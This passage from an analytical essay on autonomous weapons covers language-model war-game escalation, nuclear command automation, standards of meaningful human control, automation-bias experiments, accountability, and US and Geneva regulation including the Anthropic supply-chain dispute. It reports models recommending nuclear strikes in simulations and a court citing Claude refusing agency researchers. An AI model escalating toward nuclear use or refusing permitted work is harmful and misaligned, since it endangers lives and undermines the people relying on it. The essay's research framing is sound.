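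These models appear much less prone to escalate than Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That would account for roughly half of the gap. The rest could come from opponents provoking each other, Payne's scoring rules, or differences between the models.

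### What the simulations show about systems in use

The language-model studies provide evidence about *k* but not about the time between replies, because none of them tests speed. A turn in the 2024 simulations lasted a day, and Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to respond. The studies also provide little evidence about weapons such as the Phalanx gun or the Patriot battery, which classify targets by criteria such as speed and heading. When two countries' systems of this kind face each other, the danger depends on how their rules interact, and neither country can test that without the other's software.

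The simulations are more relevant to software that advises staffs, such as the language models in Maven. An officer who asks for options might see a nuclear threat at the top of the list, while a colleague who asks the same question an hour later might not. Neither would know that the answer was partly due to chance unless the software ran the question several times and showed how the answers differed. The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

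The games' rules can't be blamed for everything, because a real headquarters would also give its software a goal, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is a plausible one. If such goals make models escalate, users will need to test the instructions as well as the model. People would still make the decisions, but two governments that both receive aggressive advice could push *k* above 1 without any automatic weapon firing.

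### How automation could calm a crisis

Automation might also give leaders more time. If Blue's defences had shot down Red's missiles in the strait, Blue's leader could have waited until morning to decide on a response. Michael Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green allow for this possibility of more time in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), although they mostly worry about speed. They add that automation could make military communications more secure and harder to disrupt. Leaders who are confident that their orders will still get through later have less reason to rush them.

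Losing a machine usually provokes people less than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a pilot had died. But an enemy may be more willing to attack a drone, and RAND's war game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

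Software doesn't panic, and a program would probably have read the airliner's altitude correctly when the crew of the Vincennes got it wrong. But fear can also restrain people. Payne thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may treat nuclear use so calmly because they don't feel fear. This is a reason to use machines for checking facts such as altitude but have people decide how to respond.

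### Nuclear command

A false alarm is most dangerous in nuclear command, the system that warns of a nuclear attack and orders the response. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that American missiles were on their way. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* explains that the satellites' computers had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that something was wrong and did not report an attack.

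Whether an autonomous system would have fired on the same information depends on its rules, though Scientific American holds that it would have. Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A programmer could have written a rule to that effect, but would have had to think of it before the alarm.

Automatic launch is especially dangerous because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a warning system detects every attack but gives one false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one. About 99 per cent of alarms would be false, so a government that launched automatically would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

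Some nuclear automation is meant to let leaders wait before ordering a launch. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which leaders could activate in a crisis. If it detected nuclear explosions and could not reach the high command, it would let a small crew in a bunker launch the remaining missiles. A leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because the crew could still retaliate if the leader was killed. But if Perimeter made an error, only that crew could catch it.

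The main problem with some automated nuclear weapons is that they may be impossible to recall, rather than that they are fast. In a separate paper on nuclear risk, RAND (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear weapon across the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, so a journey of 6,000 kilometres would take 60 hours. But communicating under water is so difficult that the drone has to steer itself, and a government that changed its mind after an hour might be unable to call it back.

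Automation may also make nuclear threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Horowitz and a colleague suggesting that threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. This tempts governments to do what the players did in RAND's war game, with far more at stake.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use, but a person can give the final order and still rely on software for the warning and the options. A conventional flash war could also involve nuclear forces by accident. If Red's coastal radar in the strait had also been part of its nuclear warning network, Blue's drones would have damaged that network within four minutes. Red's leader would then have had to work out, with a weakened warning system, whether Blue had done it on purpose.

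## What human control means when decisions outpace people

Red's leader would still give any nuclear order in person, but with a damaged warning network and a few minutes to think, he might have little control. The same doubt applies to conventional weapons. An officer might approve every strike without understanding any of them, or might understand a swarm thoroughly but be unable to call it back after launch. Governments, armies and campaigners mostly agree that people should stay in control, but they disagree about how much understanding and power to intervene this requires.

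### Three standards

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats from a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. The memo describes a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, and so is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any real sense.

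Article 36 (2016) added four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a timely judgement and can intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable, including the people who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

Each element needs a threshold, and Article 36 doesn't set one. Critics are right that "meaningful" is vague, but Article 36, which introduced the term, says openly that it leaves the question for governments to settle. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Horowitz and Scharre identified informed action as the core of the idea. In their view, a person needs enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

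The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also defines autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon that nobody can stop. The phrase also covers the use of force in general, whereas Article 36 wants control over each individual attack. The requirement applies to design, so engineers must build weapons that allow people to exercise judgment. The directive separately requires commanders and operators to take appropriate care and obey the law.

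American officials defend the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human involvement suits both a gun that shoots down missiles and a strike in a city. That is reasonable, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity. In practice the two standards are closer than their wording suggests. The directive includes a requirement that Article 36 would have little reason to oppose: a weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.

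The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposes limits on the weapons instead of a single phrase. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it asks governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any designed or used to attack people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, radars and tanks. They would operate away from civilians, within limits on time, area and scale, and with a supervisor able to switch them off.

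| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The ICRC's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need | Information, time and power to direct the attack | Judgement that suits the circumstances | Foresight of every possible strike, and supervision |
| What the standard covers | Each attack | The use of force in general | Each strike, assessed before activation |
| Can one order cover several strikes? | Yes, if they form one attack | Yes, if appropriate | Yes, within tight limits |
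| Weapons that target people | Not ruled out by the phrase itself | Allowed | Banned |

The ICRC's list is the easiest to check because an inspector can read a time limit from a log file but can't easily judge how well an officer understood something. A commander could still meet all the numerical limits while giving the launch very little thought.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict already places three main duties on an attacker. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions*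 include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Programmers can prepare for some of this. An enemy frigate is a military objective by nature and will almost always still be one an hour later. A lorry is harder to classify, because it may carry troops in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon, with the same shape and engine heat. People are harder still to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he is helping the enemy but remains protected if he wants the weapons for himself, and the sensor data would be the same in either case.

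Proportionality always requires a judgement about the particular case, because it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage and the law gives no formula for comparing them. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage an hour before an enemy brigade crosses it and very little once the brigade has crossed. The duty to take precautions is also hard to fulfil in advance, because it continues during the attack.

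The ICRC and Article 36 both argue that these duties fall on people, who may use machines to help but cannot let them make the legal decision. In Article 36's view, a machine runs a process whose results a commander has to anticipate, and it never applies the law. Because this argument doesn't depend on how good the machine is, it is hard to refute by experiment, but it can be disputed as a reading of the law. The ICRC acknowledges that governments disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules.

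### A hospital ship enters the area

People control existing autonomous weapons mostly through decisions they make before using them. Article 36's 2013 memo describes artillery shells that release sensors over an area to detect the heat of a vehicle engine. The gunner doesn't choose the vehicle, and a tractor or a school bus might match the heat pattern. But she knows where the sensors will search, and the search is short and covers a small area, so she can find out what else is there before she fires.

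Suppose a commander sends 40 drones against three enemy frigates. He authorises them to attack warships in a square of open sea 30 kilometres wide, for two hours, with at most 12 strikes. His staff check the square and find no other ships. The frigates are military by nature, no civilians are present, and an officer is watching and can recall the drones. This comes close to what the ICRC asks for. After 50 minutes, one frigate is on fire, and a hospital ship carrying civilian doctors and patients enters the square to rescue the frigate's crew.

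The drones might misidentify the hospital ship as a warship. The hospital ship is white with red crosses, but radar doesn't detect paint, and smoke may hide the crosses from a camera. Good preparation could prevent this. Both sides should have the ship's name and description, and the commander ought to foresee that a hospital ship will go to a burning frigate. The ICRC holds that a commander must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between a weapon's activation and its strike.

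The drones could also identify every ship correctly and still make an unlawful attack. Suppose the hospital ship ties up alongside the burning frigate, and a drone selects the frigate again. The frigate is still a warship and still matches the target profile, but it can no longer fight. Sinking it would gain little, and the explosion would now kill doctors and patients. The commander's judgement, though sound when he made it, is now wrong. A programmer could prevent this attack by forbidding strikes within a kilometre of any other ship. But the enemy could then protect its undamaged frigates by keeping merchant ships beside them, which is illegal but might work, and the commander would want an exception. Deciding when to grant it would require the same weighing of military gain against harm that the rule was meant to avoid.

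The officer with the recall switch can stop some strikes, but not all. If a drone's final dive takes 10 seconds and she needs 20 to notice the hospital ship, understand the situation and act, she will be too late to stop that drone, but she can still stop the others. If the enemy is jamming her link, she can't stop any of them, so the drones need to disarm themselves when they lose contact.

Prior limits can do better than this if they are tight enough. At 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour, the hospital ship covers 56 kilometres in two hours but only 4.6 in ten minutes. If the staff check the sea for five kilometres beyond the edge of the square and authorise the swarm for ten minutes at a time, no ship that slow can arrive unnoticed during an authorisation. The commander would make 12 decisions in two hours instead of one, which is manageable. In general, the staff must check at least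 as far beyond the square as anything protected could travel before the authorisation runs out. A rescue helicopter at 250 kilometres an hour covers about 42 kilometres in ten minutes, so the staff would need to check much farther out or authorise the swarm for a shorter time.

A margin does not help when the situation changes on the spot. A frigate can surrender within seconds, and after that nobody may attack it. On land, a wounded soldier can collapse, or a family can come out of a cellar. Limits set beforehand may well be enough for a short attack on warships in open water, though some risk remains, but they are not enough in a city street, where whatever could change the judgement about an attack is already inside the area.

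They also work only if "attack" keeps a narrow meaning. A commander might call a week of strikes on an enemy fleet one attack and approve it once. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the term in this way, from a single engagement towards a whole campaign, until legal judgements were no longer about specific events. The ICRC tries to prevent this by treating each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon.

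The ICRC says that an attacker may have to use a slower weapon that allows human intervention, if one is feasible, instead of one that works too fast for anyone to intervene. This leaves the crew of a ship under missile attack far more room to automate than headquarters staff choosing which buildings to bomb, because the crew has no slower option.

### Eighty-six seconds

American targeting doctrine may be moving people from approving attacks to watching them. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the April 2026 revision envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. For now, officers still approve strikes.

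At 1,000 strikes a day, one officer on duty around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each strike (86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000). Ten officers would have about 14 minutes, but keeping ten on duty around the clock takes thirty people working eight-hour shifts. With only ten people working those shifts, the time falls to 288 seconds per strike, less than five minutes.

The calculation can also start with the time a proper check takes. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 strikes in a day takes about 333 hours of work, or 42 officers on eight-hour shifts, which is a small staff for a force that can strike that many targets. Commanders who say there was no time to check have often chosen not to assign enough officers to do it.

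Targets also don't all need the same attention. A single officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 900 obvious targets would have more than 11 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if she knows which 100 are difficult. But the school at Minab was in the database as part of a military site, so it might well have been treated as an obvious target and given 20 seconds.

Fourteen minutes also do little good if the software shows an officer only its own label and a confidence score, because she has nothing to check them against and may simply agree. She needs the original images, their dates, and some reason to think she can say no.

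### How well people supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

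People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the experimenters described the aid as highly competent. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, so the experiment can't settle the obvious worry that a brief training course could move officers from mild distrust to overconfidence. The participants were also ordinary adults who faced no consequences for being wrong.

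In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues raised the imagined stakes. Participants briefly saw images, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision most of the time, and their accuracy fell well below what they had achieved alone. The images were hard to remember, which gave people some reason to accept a second opinion, but the robot's opinion contained no information, and real target images are often poor too.

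The order of the steps also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in imaginary criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. An army could hide the software's label until an analyst has recorded what she sees, whereas Maven shows its yellow box first. Hiding the label would take longer and would be impractical for the vast number of images in which nothing has been found, but a force could do it for every target it means to strike.

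Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who catches nine in ten of the errors lets 10 bad targets through, while one who mostly defers to the software and catches only two in ten lets 80 through. There is a human in the loop in both cases. Organisations can influence how carefully officers check the software. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis in a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and argued that differences in training and doctrine affect how far crews rely on automation.

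People can also fail when the machine is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. A crewman reported a signal that suggested an F-14 fighter, probably because his equipment had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and the crew then wrongly told the captain that the plane was descending. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the possible threat.

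The US Navy's investigators thought that stress and expectation had led members of the crew to distort the data without realising it. Once they believed they were facing a fighter, they fitted each new report to that belief. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged correctly that the same aircraft was not a threat, while the captain who judged it wrongly was under attack by gunboats.

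An alert showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved the 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655. A fully automatic system might still have fired, because a simple rule could have treated the aircraft's approach, its failure to reply to warnings and the crew's hostile label as sufficient grounds. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting the system's wrong label. Both cases suggest that people and software should be able to challenge each other's judgments, although this takes longer than letting either decide alone.

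### Who answers for the attack

If a drone swarm sinks a hospital ship, somebody should answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. The programmers can say they warned buyers that the weapon would make its own choices, and the commander can say he gave a lawful order and could not have predicted this strike. Punishing the drones makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

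The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they launch. The ICRC insists that a person always makes the decision to launch, even if people talk of the weapon "deciding". On this view, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has a good reason not to launch it, and he is more to blame if he launches it anyway, because he is responsible for taking that risk.

This works well against recklessness, but less well if the commander was careful, the tests were honest, and the swarm failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. War crimes usually require intent, knowledge or at least conscious disregard of the risk, so a court would probably acquit him, as it would after an accident with ordinary weapons. His government can still owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Sparrow's gap is real but narrower than it first appears,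 and autonomy widens it mainly by producing more failures that nobody could have foreseen.

The opposite danger is that the law will blame somebody too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The officer with 86 seconds per target did not write the software, set the quota or decide how many colleagues she would have, but her name is on the approval. Article 36's demand that accountability reach the wider system partly addresses this. An army that wants to hold her responsible also has to give her the time to check and the authority to refuse, and her superiors should answer for it if they don't give her both.

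### Machines that might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines might eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It doesn't get angry when soldiers on its side are killed. It would have no reason to keep treating an airliner as a fighter when the evidence showed otherwise, and it could record what everyone around it did. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

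Arkin's opponents sometimes compare machines with an ideal human judge, which is unfair. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but admits in the title how badly it can fail. His account begins twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, and exhaustion is one fault Arkin's machines wouldn't have. If a machine reliably caused fewer unlawful deaths than tired and frightened people in the same situation, that would be a serious reason to use it, and someone who refused would owe the victims an explanation.

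The word "reliably" matters in Arkin's claim, which is about machines that people might build. The claim is most plausible for narrow tasks such as reading altitude or recognising a type of warship, and least plausible for recognising surrender, since a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to raise it may look alike to a sensor. Total mistakes also depend on the number of attacks. If people strike 200 targets and 2 per cent of those strikes are wrong, they make four mistakes. A machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time but strikes 1,000 targets makes ten. A force that automates to hit more targets can therefore become more accurate and still kill more people by mistake.

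### Killing without judgement

Some people would object to autonomous killing even if the machine never made a mistake. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, holds that any decision to use force should show great care and respect for the value of human life. A machine that matches a man to a target profile doesn't know that he is alive or that killing him is grave. Nobody has considered whether this particular man has to die, or had the chance to spare him when the law allowed killing him. On this view, the attack treats him as an object even if it is lawful.

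The common objection to the dignity argument is that war has always killed people this way. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the soldiers in it, and it is not obvious that a soldier dies with more dignity because a frightened 19-year-old shot him. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack that trench that morning and could have refused. But a commander who sends a swarm against one trench for ten minutes has made much the same decision. The argument is strongest against weapons that search for people over wide areas and long periods, because no human has decided to attack anyone in particular.

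The dignity objection to autonomous weapons is harder to defend if the machines kill fewer civilians by mistake. Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would mistakenly kill ten civilians and machines would kill four. Anyone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity accepts six more deaths so that soldiers do the killing instead. Some philosophers would accept this, as they would reject torture even if it saved lives. Others would say that the civilians would choose the machines if anyone could ask them beforehand.

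The dignity argument is also hard to reconcile with the distinction between people and objects. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow tightly limited ones against warships, for the practical reasons that warships are easier to recognise and rarely change their status. But a frigate may have 200 people aboard. If it is wrong for a machine to kill a sailor without human judgement, it is hard to see why aiming at the hull makes it acceptable. A defender of the argument could reply that a person still chose the class of ship and the area of sea, but a person could also choose a class of soldier and an area of land.

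## Rules that would limit automated war

Governments can limit automated war without first settling every argument about dignity and blame. Several rules exist and others are in draft, but they were written mostly with single weapons in mind, while hyperwar depends on how many weapons act together and how fast.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It binds only the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The 2023 version calls for appropriate levels of human judgment and requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

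The directive exempts weapons that defend a ship or a base against a sudden or massive attack from senior review if an operator supervises them. It does not apply to cyber operations, or to targeting software that is separate from a weapon. Automation has gone furthest in ship defences, cyber operations and targeting software. A swarm built to find and attack tanks would need both reviews, but a commander could then launch it every day for a year without another review. The directive therefore slows the arrival of some offensive weapons but does little to limit the pace of fighting once they are in use.

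President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and told the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A strike that an officer approves would meet that requirement, but so would a swarm that picks all its own targets after an authorised commander has launched it, so the phrase alone would not require a person to approve each target. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

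The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress could go further and write limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step towards this, though panel approval comes early in the legislative process.

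### The "AI-first" policy

Other Pentagon orders push towards automation. In a January 2026 memo, the department committed itself to becoming an "AI-first" force "across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The memo binds the whole department to use more AI, so if it has any effect, it makes hyperwar more likely. Much of that AI could still be decision support. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has said a planned network of AI agents would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

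The targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a move from AI that supports decisions to AI that people only monitor. It says that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The passage is a forecast in a chapter on the future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon.

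On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later its planners had near-term deadlines set by an internal memo (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a separate memo on weapons against drones, approving officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and justify any refusal in writing. Legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons.

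The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI call for verification and real-time monitoring. They have the status of a memo, so officials are supposed to follow them but are not bound to. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. This may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage. But KJZZ reports that the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

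### Anthropic's two conditions

A supplier can also set limits by contract, as Anthropic did when it ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic's terms would have applied only to the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's products, and they would not have ruled out software that suggests targets to an officer, which is how Claude reportedly worked in Maven.

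The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on the weapons themselves than their quarrel suggests. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. They disagreed about who may decide whether that position changes. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point, since voters did not elect Anthropic. But a supplier may know better than its customer how its model fails, and "lawful" is a weak limit when the government alone can rewrite the main policy on autonomous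 weapons.

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the first designation as invalid and as retaliation for the company's public statements. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's justification in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a product.

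The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority considered it sufficient that the company had trained the model. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted the concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge concluded that the second statute, too, requires malicious intent.

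Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to hear the case again. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has stopped using the company's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

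A final victory for Anthropic would not limit hyperwar, because the Pentagon can buy models from companies that accept its terms. The June memorandum also requires contracts to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing AI systems the military relies on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026). Commanders don't want software that its maker could switch off during a battle, but this requirement also removes the maker as a check on how the military uses it.

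### Two more years in Geneva

International rules could bind rivals at the same time. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Many governments favour a new two-tier agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate the rest. The Red Cross's proposal has the same structure.

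A group of government experts has been drafting a "rolling text" based on the approach. The 2025 versions define autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does and would require states to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate". In 2026 the experts agreed on the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

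The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

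The experts instead received two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Both descriptions seem fair. The experts had previously worked only on elements of an instrument, and are now to write the instrument itself. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and a protocol that emerged in 2028 would bind only the states that ratified it.

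Even a binding version of the 2025 draft would probably restrict hyperwar but not prevent it. The draft's limits on time and area would rule out weapons that roam for days in search of targets. But two fleets could each release a thousand drones into an agreed stretch of sea for ten minutes, and the draft sets no minimum time for a decision. Software that proposes targets for officers to approve falls outside the draft's definition, so officers could keep approving a strike every few seconds.

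### Votes, bans and pledges

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Later resolutions passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in 2024, and by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiations, according to Anews. None of these resolutions is binding, so by themselves they do not limit hyperwar.

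A majority of states could use the Assembly to start treaty talks in a forum where no single state could block them. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the consensus process and got their treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise bind mostly countries that are unlikely to fight a hyperwar.

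China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it described "unacceptable" weapons by five features: they are lethal, people have no control during the whole process, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to behave in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one that people can switch off would be acceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so this ban would not limit hyperwar even if every state signed it.

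Nuclear weapons are the one area where rivals have made matching promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises without inspections, and even if governments keep them, they rule out only automatic launch.

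| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Whom it binds | Status, December 2026 | Effect on hyperwar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design for human judgment, and two reviews | US armed forces | In force, update overdue | Slows some new weapons |
| "AI-first" policy | More AI throughout the department | US defence department | In force | Makes it more likely |
| Anthropic's terms | No fully autonomous weapons using its models | Its military customers | Pentagon has stopped using its products, rehearing request pending | Untouched |
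| Geneva instrument | Ban some weapons and limit the rest | States that join, if it is binding | Experts have until 2028 | Confines it |
| UN resolutions | Talks towards an agreement | Nobody | 163 states in favour in committee | Untouched |
| China's proposed ban | No weapons with all five features | Nobody so far | National position | Untouched |
| Nuclear pledges | People decide on nuclear use | The governments that made them, politically | Standing | Rules out automatic nuclear launch only |

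### Can anyone check?

Husain objects to any attempt to write rules to limit automated war, arguing that AI is a science and that nobody can detect it or ban it like a bomb. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, and if it tests the weapon, seismographs around the world detect the explosion. The program that lets a drone choose its own target fits on a memory stick, and much of it may come from civilian software.

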